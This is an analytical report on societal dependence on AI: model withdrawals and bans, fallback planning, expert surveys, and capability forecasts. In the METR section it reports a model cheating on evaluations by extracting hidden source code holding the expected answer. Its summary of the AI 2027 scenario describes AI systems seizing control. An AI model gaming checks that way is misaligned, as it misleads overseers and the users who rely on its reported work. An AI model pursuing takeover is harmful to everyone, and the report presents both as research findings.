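Financial analysts may be a better test than programmers, because many work on company networks that prevent staff from getting round a block. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared analysts in Italy with foreign analysts who covered the same companies. During the ban, the Italian analysts' reports showed fewer signs of AI-written text, and the analysts issued fewer earnings forecasts than the foreign ones. Forecasts also became less accurate.

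The effects were larger among analysts whose earlier reports had looked more like AI writing. This is some of the best evidence from Italy that people who rely on AI more lose more when it is withdrawn. Lost skill is an unlikely explanation, because OpenAI had released ChatGPT only four months before the ban and these analysts had forecast earnings without it until then. They had probably planned their work around a tool that saved them time, and then had to do the same work without it.

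An earlier version of the study, *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023), estimated that Italian companies whose work ChatGPT could most affect lost around 9% of their value during the ban, relative to less exposed companies. The Italian market as a whole did not change significantly.

A month without ChatGPT could hardly have reduced companies' value by 9%. If a company's shares sell for 15 times its annual profit, losing a whole month's profit would cost it only about 0.6% of its value. Investors were presumably worried about what Italy or the European Union might do next. In a related comparison of more and less exposed industries, Bertomeu and colleagues found no notable recovery in the two months after ChatGPT returned, which fits that explanation. The share prices are therefore evidence of what investors expected, but only weak evidence of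 how well companies coped.

### The removal and return of GPT-4o

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI released a new model, GPT-5, and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users had been talking to GPT-4o for over a year. Some wrote publicly that they had lost a friend or a partner, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, after about two weeks' notice, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

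The attachment was more common than the 0.1% figure suggests. People with free accounts could no longer choose GPT-4o, so the share was higher among those who could. ChatGPT also had hundreds of millions of users, so even 0.1% could mean hundreds of thousands of people.

These users still had GPT-5, which was in the same app and could do most of the same tasks, so the people who protested wanted a particular chatbot back, often for its manner. Their reaction is evidence of emotional dependence, but the strength of that dependence is hard to judge because OpenAI brought the chatbot back before anyone could see how people would have managed without it.

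Margondai and colleagues predict that dependence on AI could end in "preference inversion", when people prefer their dependence and no longer experience it as a loss. Restoring their autonomy would then be a cultural and political problem that better design alone could not solve. The campaign for GPT-4o could be an early example, but people also protest when they lose products they could easily live without, as Coca-Cola's customers did when it changed its recipe in 1985. A better test would be to follow the most attached users for several months after the February retirement. If by summer most of them felt much as they had before it, they had a strong preference but probably not a lasting dependence.

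### Nineteen days without Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 users around the world lost access to Claude Fable 5, a leading AI model, because of a US government order. Anthropic had released the model only days earlier, together with Mythos 5, a version with fewer restrictions offered to a limited group. According to The News International's *Fable 5 returns* (2026), the US Department of Commerce ordered the company on June 12 to cut off access because of concerns about export controls. The Geek's *Claude Fable 5 возвращается*, a Russian news item, says the order barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, and gave the company 90 minutes to comply. It cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials feared some prompts could make Fable 5 produce information useful for cyberattacks.

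Fable 5 came back on July 1. According to The Geek, Politico reported that the government had lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to look harder for risks, cooperate with officials on new releases and report malicious use.

The case provides little evidence about dependence on Fable 5, because a few days is too short for people to become dependent on a model. The order also named only two models, so users could turn to other AI systems. News reports describe users' complaints but give no figures for how many switched or how much work stopped.

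The case is better evidence of how suddenly a supplier can become unable to provide a system. Anthropic had 90 minutes' notice, and its customers can't have had more. A company that had moved its customer service to Fable 5 would have needed another system ready that afternoon.

When the model returned, Anthropic added a filter that blocks sensitive requests, and warned that the filter might also stop some legitimate programming tasks, according to IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'*. A group called BridgeMind said that Fable 5's score on its debugging test had fallen from 86.2 to 25.9, partly because the filter kept passing tasks to an older model. Nobody has independently verified that result.

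Subscribers then nearly lost Fable 5 again, because Anthropic planned to remove it from ordinary subscriptions a week after its return and charge for each use. It extended subscribers' access to July 12 after a backlash, according to Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026). Charging for each use can shut out people on tight budgets, as a ban would.

### What people did instead

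People who lose access to an AI system can switch to another one, bypass the block, do the work themselves, or leave it undone. Each response indicates something different about their dependence on AI.

Switching to another AI system shows that a person can do without the first one, but it is little evidence of whether she can do without AI altogether. Someone who moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5 had an AI system throughout. If every customer of a banned chatbot signed up with a rival that evening, the ban would cause almost no disruption, and people would depend on AI as much as before.

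Italy is more informative because there were fewer alternatives in 2023, though the researchers disagree about how many. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that Claude and Google's Bard remained accessible in Italy. Bonabi and colleagues reply that neither had launched there yet, and they appear to be right, since Google did not open Bard to the European Union until July. However, the order did not cover Microsoft's Bing chatbot or GitHub Copilot, a paid tool that then completed code as programmers typed it.

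Bonabi and colleagues looked for signs that programmers had switched to Copilot. If many had, the ban should have done less harm to projects in languages that Copilot supported. Output fell by 5.2% on those projects and by 8.5% on projects in other languages. The researchers regard these figures as similar, and the gap is small enough to be due to chance. But switching would also produce a gap in this direction, so some programmers may have switched.

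Many Italians seem to have got round the block. The usual method is a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a computer appear to be in another country. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that Google searches about VPNs jumped on the first working day of the ban. The number of people using Tor bridges, another way of evading blocks, was about 9% higher over the week than they would have expected without the ban. People who got round the ban preferred going to some trouble over doing without ChatGPT, but they may still have been able to do their work without it. A free VPN takes a few minutes to set up, so even a mild preference could explain the increase.

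This makes it harder to interpret the 6.4% fall in programmers' output, which is an average for all the Italian developers in the study, including those who had never used ChatGPT and those who still had it through a VPN. If half of the developers used ChatGPT and half of those users got round the ban, only a quarter would have lost the tool, and their output would have had to fall by about 26% to bring the average down by 6.4%. Nobody knows the true shares, but the effect on people who lost ChatGPT was probably larger than 6.4%.

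Bonabi and colleagues tried to deal with this by looking only at the first week, when they assumed few people had set up a VPN, and found similar effects. That assumption is doubtful, because searches for VPNs were highest at the very start.

Most of the work evidently continued. Some people must have gone back to writing code by hand, since output fell by far less than the total ChatGPT users produced. Researchers cannot tell from GitHub's records whether a programmer worked more slowly or put a task off until May, because both lower the count, although only the programmer who kept working has shown that she can work without AI. The analysts' results have the same weakness, because an analyst who skipped a forecast might have been able to write it with more time. To tell the difference, researchers would have to ask people what they did with particular tasks during the ban.

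Italy's experience also can't show how people would cope today. In spring 2023, few organisations had rebuilt their procedures around ChatGPT, and everyone who used it at work had recently done the same work without it. A similar ban now would also affect people who have never done their jobs without AI.

### The right to switch off and the ability to do so

Italy's regulator ordered ChatGPT off, apparently with little disruption. It might not be able to do the same once hospitals and tax offices ran on such a system. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that an organisation can keep the legal authority to stop an AI system, and physical access to it, yet find the system harder and harder to stop because there is no workable alternative.

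Suppose a city uses an AI system to dispatch its ambulances. The city can cancel the contract at any time, and an engineer could shut the system down in a minute. But the control room, which had 40 dispatchers ten years earlier, now has six, who mostly watch a screen. If the system starts sending ambulances to the wrong addresses one night, the manager on duty has to weigh its mistakes against the delays if six people took over. She may reasonably leave the faulty system running, because the city has dismissed most of the dispatchers who could replace it.

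*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that this is not inevitable. It suggests keeping independent fallback systems, maintaining staff expertise and testing transitions in advance, all of which make stopping easier. This part of the paper is an argument and includes no data on how often organisations lose the ability to stop.

### Who keeps a way back

Hospitals show that organisations can keep a fallback for a system they use all day. In 2016 the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services reported that nearly all the hospitals it surveyed had a written plan for working without their electronic patient records. More than half had had an unplanned disruption to those records, and about a quarter of those said it had delayed patients' care. Federal rules require such plans, which is probably why they are so common.

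A fallback also has to work on the scale the organisation needs. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Most US airlines recovered within a few days, but Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, largely because the software that matches crews to flights could not catch up. Delta still had its pilots and aircraft, but no quick way to work out by hand who should fly where.

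Staff who know the work are harder to keep than a written plan, because they cost money every month and seem unnecessary while the system runs well. Rehearsals before a real shutdown give them practice, as simulator sessions do for pilots, and show which skills they have forgotten. If a hospital switched off its scan-reading system for one planned morning a month, it would learn how long its doctors take to read scans without it, and it could call in extra staff if they fell behind.

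People may still need time to regain a skill after an AI system is shut down. Margondai and colleagues argue that people should share responsibility for the work with the system's developers and the organisation that uses it, and take back full responsibility only once they have shown that they can do the work again. Otherwise an employer could switch off a faulty system and blame a dispatcher the next day for being slow.

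European financial firms have to do some of this by law. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires most of them to test their continuity plans at least once a year. They must also have a plan for leaving any technology supplier that supports an important part of their business, which would include an AI supplier. But this plan may name another AI company as the replacement, so a bank could comply and still have nobody who can assess a loan without AI.

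Changing supplier is usually the cheapest protection. To prepare, a firm can keep its instructions and records in a form that several models can use, and test a second model on the firm's work before it needs one. It can also keep a copy of a model that the developer has published for anyone to run, because no supplier can switch that copy off remotely. But two suppliers may rely on the same data centres or fall under the same government order. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that a fallback helps only if it is sufficiently independent of the failure it is meant to cover.

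We have much less evidence about how many companies take such precautions for AI in particular. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched public documents from 200 of the world's largest companies for any mention of 24 risks from AI. Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged none of the risks. The researchers estimate that 62% of the 1,000 largest acknowledge none, plus or minus about eight percentage points.

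These figures are only indirect evidence about fallbacks. A company may have an excellent plan and never publish it, or mention a risk in its annual report and do nothing about it, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge. A more useful survey would record when each company last ran an important process for a full day without AI, how many people it took and how much of the work they finished.

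## What experts expect when they are surveyed

Few organisations have tested how well they would work without AI, so claims about future dependence rest largely on expert opinion. Researchers collect that opinion in three main ways. In an open *canvass*, they invite as many knowledgeable people as they can and report the replies. In a *Delphi study*, the same experts answer in several rounds and see each other's anonymous answers between them. A *forecasting panel* answers questions precise enough to check later, such as what share of working hours will involve AI in 2030.

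A canvass is a good way to collect arguments but a poor way to count how many experts accept them. A Delphi study can clear up misunderstandings, but its participants can also agree on something false. Only a panel builds up a record of how accurate its forecasts have been.

### Control over decisions in 2035

In the summer of 2022, the Pew Research Center and Elon University asked developers, business people, academics and activists whether, by 2035, AI systems would be designed to let people easily control most of the technology-aided decisions that affect their lives. Of the 540 people who responded, 56% said no and 44% said yes (Anderson and Rainie, 2023, *The Future of Human Agency*).

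The pessimists argued that the companies and governments that run these systems gain little from giving users more control. They also thought people prefer convenience and the systems are too complex for most users to direct. Paul Jones, an emeritus professor of information science, said people once learned to write careful database queries, but now say a few words to a voice assistant and mostly accept what comes back. They could override the default settings but rarely do.

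The optimists expected customers to demand control and governments to require it. Marc Rotenberg, who heads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, predicted that laws would set high standards for human oversight and that systems that failed to meet them would be shut down. The EU's AI Act now requires human oversight, though that doesn't ensure that people can provide it. Jon Lebkowsky, a digital strategist, thought AI would support the most serious decisions without making them, because developers know how hard it is to replace human judgement.

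The question was about design, so the answers are hard to apply to dependence. A satellite navigation device is easy to control because a driver can choose another route with one tap, but she may still be lost without it. Someone could therefore answer "yes" and still expect a great deal of dependence. J. Nathan Matias of Cornell University expected society to keep delegating decisions to complex systems. He thought it mattered more which humans controlled those systems and whether anyone would hold those people to account.

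Elon University repeated the exercise between December 2025 and February 2026, this time without Pew. It invited more than 4,000 experts and 386 responded. *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age* (Anderson and Rainie, 2026) reports that 82% of respondents expected AI to play a significantly larger role in daily life and key social systems within ten years, and another 13% expected this in 20 to 30 years. 56% expected that AI, once significantly more advanced, would "influence, guide or control" most or nearly all human activities and decisions.

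That wording is too broad to measure loss of human control, because it covers both influencing a decision, as a film recommendation does, and making one, as an automatic loan refusal does. Someone who expects AI to make constant suggestions but few decisions could have given the same answer as someone who expects it to run the country.

The essays are more informative. Respondents worried most about loss of agency, and many thought most people would accept AI's influence passively. In Elon University's *Building Human Resilience for the Age of AI* (2026), Anderson describes the main risk as a slow shift of agency away from people, until they find it hard to question or even notice what has changed. This resembles Kulveit and colleagues' account of gradual disempowerment.

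Other respondents were hopeful. Adam Thierer, who works on technology policy, argued that people are remarkably good at coping with change and would adapt to AI too. Doc Searls, an internet pioneer, hoped people would own and run their own AI, much as they came to own personal computers. Owning it would protect them from a supplier who changes or withdraws a model, but they could still forget how to do the work they give it.

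### What a nonrandom sample rules out

Anderson and Rainie describe both canvasses as nonscientific because the respondents were not a random sample of experts. Fewer than one in ten of the people invited in 2026 replied, and those who did may have been unusually worried or interested.

When opinion is evenly divided, a small difference in response rates can make one side look like the majority. Suppose a university invites 4,000 experts, half of whom are worried about AI. If 11% of the worried experts and 8% of the others reply, the university receives 220 replies from worried experts and 160 from the others, so 58% of respondents are worried. The 56–44 split in the first canvass could easily have arisen this way.

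For the same reason, nobody can calculate a margin of error for these percentages or treat a change between two canvasses as a change in expert opinion. Some experts took part in both, including Alf Rehn, a professor of innovation in Denmark. In 2022 he expected technology to improve some decisions and quietly weaken human agency in others. By 2026 he was warning of resilience that looks like stability "but is actually surrender". His tone had darkened, but one person's change is little evidence of a wider shift.

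The general public is easier to sample than AI experts, because researchers can pick addresses at random but have no complete list of experts. In April 2025 Pew reported that 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 56% of the AI experts it had surveyed. Elon University's surveys of the public have mostly covered how people use chatbots. In one from January 2025, about half of the users said the AI model they used was smarter than they were. If they meant it, they had a reason to defer to the model even when it was wrong. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people who trusted AI more followed its wrong answers more often.

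### The Delphi study's ratings

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Delphi study of 272 experts from 37 countries. In September 2025 the experts rated 24 risks from AI and could explain their ratings. In October and again in November, they saw how the others had answered, read anonymous comments, and could revise their ratings. Anonymity keeps well-known experts from swaying the group by reputation alone.

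One of the 24 risks was "loss of human agency and autonomy". The definition covered people delegating key decisions to AI, and AI systems making decisions that reduce human control. People might then feel disempowered, lose the ability to shape a fulfilling life, or become mentally enfeebled. The definition combines delegation, lost autonomy and lost skill, which can occur separately.

For each risk they knew about, experts spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). An expert who gave the levels 20, 20, 30, 20 and 10 points, in that order, would be predicting an average severity of 2.8 and a 10% chance of catastrophe. Experts did this once assuming that nobody would take further measures against AI risks, and once assuming "pragmatic mitigations", meaning sensible and cost-effective efforts by governments and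 organisations.

The five most severe risks, which included dangerous capabilities, cyberattacks and weapons, and the centralisation of power, had average severities between 3.44 and 3.49. Loss of agency was not among them. With mitigation, the average severity of every risk fell by about 0.4 to 0.5 points, but the experts still gave all 24 risks more than a 5% chance of catastrophe on average, and five of them more than 10%. Loss of agency was not among the five above 10%, so its average must lie between about 5% and 10%.

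The study behind the 5% chance of catastrophe within five years set a low bar for catastrophe. More than a million deaths would count, but so would a financial loss of more than $100 billion, which is less than a thousandth of the world's annual output. One expert pointed out that a million software engineers earning $100,000 each would lose that much if they were out of work for a year, even if society as a whole was flourishing.

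However, the scale gave experts no obvious place to record a slow loss of autonomy, such as people in a rich and peaceful country gradually ceasing to think for themselves. It covers ten kinds of harm, including deaths, financial losses, and damage to rights, privacy and democracy, but not loss of skill or judgement. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may be easier to picture for security threats than for gradual social change.

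This may be why experts judged overreliance, a separate item on the list, so inconsistently. It came eighth when experts chose the three risks that worried them most, but twentieth for severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may have had concerns the severity scale did not fully capture. The groups answering also differed, because everyone chose top concerns but only experts with relevant knowledge rated a risk's severity.

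A five-year period is also short for this kind of harm. One expert chose loss of agency as a top concern because people might neglect it until 2030, even though the best chances to prevent the worst outcomes might come before then. Such a risk would deserve high priority now despite a low rating for harm by 2030.

The experts disagreed about who should prevent the loss. One held users mainly responsible, since they decide what to delegate. Another moved most of the responsibility to AI developers after reading the comments, because a system's basic design determines how much autonomy it leaves people. Both have a point, since a user can choose to write her own letter but cannot remove a design feature that encourages her not to.

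The probabilities deserve caution because the participants were specialists in AI risk, who may be more worried than other experts, and nobody had tested their skill at forecasting. Saeri and colleagues say that the estimates broadly agree with those on forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". By that standard, a 10% estimate would agree with a 1% estimate, although a government would probably respond to them very differently.

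### What forecasting panels expect

The US-based Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, *superforecasters* (people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) and members of the public. The median expert forecast that AI would assist 18% of working hours in 2030, or about seven hours of a forty-hour week. Executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey used AI for about an hour and a half a week, so the forecast implies a large increase, although the two figures cover different groups of workers. The median expert also expected 15% of adults to use AI for companionship in 2030 and 30% in 2040.

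These forecasts are about reliance rather than dependence. Companionship may be the more worrying of the two, because Kirk and colleagues found evidence that a chatbot's design can increase attachment.

The panel also forecasts *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly everything people's minds can do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks they do. The system may cost up to five times as much as human labour. A footnote to the same article defines AGI differently, as AI that beats the best human performance on most non-physical work.

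In April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree AGI existed before 2100. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave 80%, and a date of 2047.

The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century, so news reports would be wrong to shorten the result to "experts expect AGI by 2050". Multiplying the two medians gives about a 40% chance by 2050, and the chance does not reach 50% until the later 2050s. This calculation is rough because it combines the medians of two separate questions.

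AGI by this definition would not necessarily mean dominance by AI and robots. If an AI bookkeeper cost five times as much as a human one, employers would have a good reason to keep the human. The definition also leaves out physical work. But people can depend on far weaker systems, as did the accountants whose firm dropped its software.

In the same survey, experts and the public predicted whether AI would make people better or worse at several things over the next 20 years. 58.3% of experts expected people to get better at making difficult decisions, compared with 36.9% of the public, while 39% of the public expected people to get worse. The table shows the answers to three other questions.

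| Expectation for the next 20 years | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's overall effect on the US will be positive | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
| People will get better at solving problems | 72.7% | 69.8% | 48.6% |
| People will get worse at forming meaningful relationships | 68.4% | 50.9% | 66.7% |

The experts may have been thinking of people who still have access to AI. If so, their forecast about decisions could be right even if everyone's unaided judgement declined. A doctor with a good diagnostic system may make better decisions than she ever did alone, but worse ones when the system fails. The institute could distinguish the two cases by asking separately about decisions made with and without AI.

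The institute found that 42% of members of the public expected a positive overall effect, compared with 17% in Pew's random sample a year earlier. The two groups of experts gave almost the same answer as each other. Public opinion may have changed in that year, but differences in who took part and how the researchers asked the question probably explain much of the gap.

### Economists and the all-purpose robot

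Another survey is more relevant to the idea of machines doing most work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) surveyed 69 leading economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. They judged which of several scenarios the world in 2030 would most resemble.

In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms all humans at many tasks and can run a business as well as a competent chief executive. Robots do nearly all household and industrial tasks faster than people. The economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average. They gave 47% to a moderate scenario, in which AI finishes five-day programming tasks and robots can find their way around a home and do basic chores. They gave the remaining 39% to slower progress.

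Each scenario describes progress in software, science, the arts and robotics together, and respondents had to choose the closest match overall, so the 14% is not the probability of such robots. An economist who expected excellent software but clumsy robots might still have assigned some probability to the rapid scenario, and one who expected excellent factory robots but mediocre AI-written novels might have chosen the moderate one.

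The economists expected surprisingly little change in employment even in the rapid scenario, in which robots can do nearly everything in a factory by 2030. They predicted that the share of American adults working or looking for work would fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 59.1% in 2030 and 55% in 2050. They attributed about half of the fall by 2050, or roughly 10 million jobs, to AI.

The economists expected slow change because electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity after they became widespread. They also pointed out that power stations and data centres take years to build, and that businesses need time to reorganise. These are good reasons to expect a delay until 2030, but they are less convincing for 2050, because by then companies would have had two decades to install the robots. The economists were also very unsure. Their 80% range for the share of adults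 in the workforce in 2050 ran from 45.5% to 61%.

They expected a larger change in the distribution of wealth. In the rapid scenario, the richest tenth of Americans would hold 80% of the country's wealth by 2050, a share last reached in 1939. This forecast is consistent with the concentration of wealth that the Alignment Forum critic of gradual disempowerment conceded.

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about policy. Nearly 72% of the economists supported a retraining programme for unemployed people leaving jobs at high risk of automation, but they gave it only a 10% chance of becoming law. In the rapid scenario, they expected it to bring about 2.76 million more people into the workforce. Such retraining helps a displaced accountant find different work, but it does not preserve the skills needed to do the accounts if the software fails.

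### How earlier forecasts turned out

In 2018 Pew and Elon University canvassed 979 experts about life with AI in 2030, and 63% thought most people would be better off. The experts' worries included what Pew called "dependence lock-in", the weakening of people's mental, social and survival skills as they rely on machines. The prediction is hard to check because nobody specified how to measure whether people were better off.

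AI Impacts, a research group, has repeatedly asked AI researchers when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave an even chance by 2061 in the 2016 survey and by 2060 in the 2022 survey. In 2023, after ChatGPT, the date moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. Researchers who changed their forecasts that much after a single development probably had no firm basis for the earlier date.

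The wording matters even more. AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task, and others when machines would be able to take over every occupation. In 2023 the date for occupations was 2116, 69 years later than the date for tasks, even though a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job.

In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters how likely an AI system was to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, by 2025. Experts put the chance at 8.6% and superforecasters at 2.3%. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached that standard in July 2025. The institute later concluded that both groups had underestimated progress in AI.

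More recent forecasts may also prove too low. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of software tasks a model can complete by how long they take a skilled person. When the spring 2026 survey opened, the best model could complete tasks of about an hour and a half with 80% success. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster 3.5. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR added a model that reached 3.1 hours. For those medians to be right, progress would have to almost stop for the rest of the year.

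The panel has been raising its expectations. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the same people twice how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and farming a 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Superforecasters now expect some milestones sooner than the experts do. For example, their median forecast for when AI will reach 80% success on eight-hour software tasks is 2028, while the experts' is 2030.

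The misses above concern what AI can do in tests, so they don't show that everything will happen sooner than experts say. Forecasts of what employers will do with AI have sometimes been too early. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a leading AI researcher, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better within five years. Hospitals bought the software and kept hiring radiologists. Dependence requires both capable AI and organisations that rebuild their work around it, so an expert who correctly predicts what AI can do can still be badly wrong about how organisations will use it.

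### The missing question about going back

None of these surveys asked whether people could stop depending on AI once they had started, but some experts raised the question themselves. One participant in the Delphi study wrote that overreliance reinforces itself and becomes extremely difficult to reverse once institutions have adopted it. Another feared that society would come to depend so heavily on a vast system of AI agents that nobody could "just turn it off" to find out what had gone wrong. In Elon's canvass, Salman Khatani, who manages a futures institute in Pakistan, estimated that the world had perhaps five to ten years to act before AI's role became too entrenched to change.

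These are individual opinions, and nobody asked the other respondents the same question, so we can't tell how many would agree. The closest any of the surveys came was the Delphi study's comparison of harm with and without mitigation, which concerned preventing harm rather than recovering from it. Saeri and colleagues say they did not ask which measures would work or how easily people could reduce each risk.

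A forecasting panel could make testable predictions about how reversible dependence on AI is. It might forecast what share of hospitals that use AI to read scans in 2030 will have worked a full day without it during the previous year, and how many patients' results were late. It could also forecast how many companies using the most popular AI model would keep serving customers if a government suspended that model for a month, and how many would do so only by switching to another model. The economists have already forecast employment in a world of capable robots, so a panel could answer conditional questions like these. Its forecasts could then be compared with what happens in the next long suspension.

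## Forecasts built from trends and scenarios for AI and robots

Forecasters can extend a measured trend or describe a possible future in detail rather than poll experts. Most such forecasts focus on what machines will be able to do. But for AI and robots to dominate, organisations would also have to adopt them, delegate decisions to them, and lose the staff and skills that would let people take over again.

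A bank that automates its lending could go through all four stages. The software becomes as good as a loan officer at judging applications. The bank buys it, stops requiring an officer's approval, and eventually dismisses the officers who could do the work without it. The bank could also stop at any stage. If each stage had a 70% chance of happening once the previous one had, the chance of reaching the end would be only 24%. Even a very accurate forecast of AI's abilities therefore leaves the three later stages uncertain.

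### The length of task AI can complete

The best-known capability trend comes from METR, the organisation behind the software tests whose results the forecasting panel tried to predict. A model's *time horizon* is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

METR pays people to do a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and times them. According to the programming blog emptysqua.re, a task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded, an average that one very slow person skews less than an ordinary mean. METR then gives a model the same tasks, fits a curve to its successes and failures, and finds the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. This length is the model's time horizon. A model that finishes nearly all ten-minute tasks, half of the four-hour ones and few that take two days has a time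 horizon of about four hours.

The horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2 (2019) to 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025), doubling roughly every seven months. By November 2026, it was doubling every 3.6 months, and models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays a report by The Information.

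A doubling every 3.6 months is about a tenfold increase each year. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, had already calculated that pace and predicted it would slow in 2026 or 2027. The reason was that companies had been rapidly raising the share of computing power they spent on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and that share cannot keep rising for long. The slowdown has not appeared yet. If the current pace continued, models would go from doing a week's work to doing a year's, about 50 times as much, in some 20 months, or by the summer of 2028.

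### Why the time horizon has become hard to measure

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update, also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure" in its full title. One reason is that people have to do the tasks too. METR's original testers had to stop after eight hours, so METR could not time a week-long task in the same way. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original set. A horizon of a week therefore depends partly on those estimates.

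Models also cheat on tests. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected these attempts and whether it counted them as failures. A company that gave such a model a real job might likewise receive work that passed every check but did not do what the company wanted.

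Finally, METR's trend comes from tasks whose answers a computer can check, and companies can train models on such tasks much more easily than on tasks that call for judgement. METR has also begun to test judgement. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are only two tasks, but they are more like the decisions that matter most for autonomy than fixing a program is.

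### How AI does on real research

Two AI companies have published figures on how AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) perform on their researchers' actual work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (updated November 2026) estimates that agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the software that runs a finished model.

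In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that such figures undermine METR's trend as a guide to real work. He calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The horizons inferred from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively, and he finds the gap is growing.

The size of that gap is uncertain, because Naam compares the companies' figures with a horizon extrapolated from a general index of AI capability, not one METR measured directly. METR's testers also knew less about each task than a specialist would. Naam reports that specialists might be up to ten times as fast as these testers, which could explain much of the difference but would still leave a threefold or fourfold gap.

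OpenAI's figures also show rapid progress. In October, agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long, so the length of task they could do at those success rates more than doubled in seven months. METR's latest doubling time would imply almost a fourfold increase in those seven months. Progress may well have been slower still at 80% success, the level Naam uses, and employers who want to leave AI unsupervised need at least that much reliability.

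### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, is unusual because it covers every stage from advances in AI capability to the loss of human control. In the scenario, a fictional company automates its own AI research during 2027, and AI systems far more capable than people soon follow. Governments and companies let these systems make more and more decisions, and robots take over industry. In one ending the AI systems kill nearly everyone, and in the other a small group of people keeps control of them.

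A story with that many steps is unlikely to come true as written. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, says that vague forecasts are more likely to be true, but that working through a detailed one is valuable even if it is improbable. When they began writing, the scenario's timing was close to the median forecast of its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, so Kokotajlo thought the events were about as likely to happen later than described as sooner.

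In early 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. It found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the descriptive predictions were on track. At that rate, the events predicted for the 33 months from publication to the end of 2027 would take about 51 months, which would move the scenario's climax to the summer of 2029.

The group now forecasts a milestone it calls the *automated coder*, the point at which an AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median forecast for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. In August the group reported that its forecast dates had moved slightly earlier again and that it was somewhat more confident in them. The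 timing is still very uncertain, given that the median moved by more than a year in three months.

The automated coder forecast is partly about dependence, because it concerns whether a company would give up its human coders or its AI. OpenAI asked its researchers a milder version of this question. The median researcher would have traded 40% of the team's headcount to keep the best coding agents for three months. This doesn't show that the researchers could not work without AI, since the question was hypothetical and they still had both. But a company that acted on such answers would be dismissing some of the people it could fall back on if it lost the AI.

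### Whether AI is already speeding up its own development

The scenario depends on AI speeding up AI research. The best evidence for this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concluded that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast as before. The range is wide, roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, according to commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's researchers estimate that about 80% of the acceleration could be due to greater use of AI in research, according to Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026).

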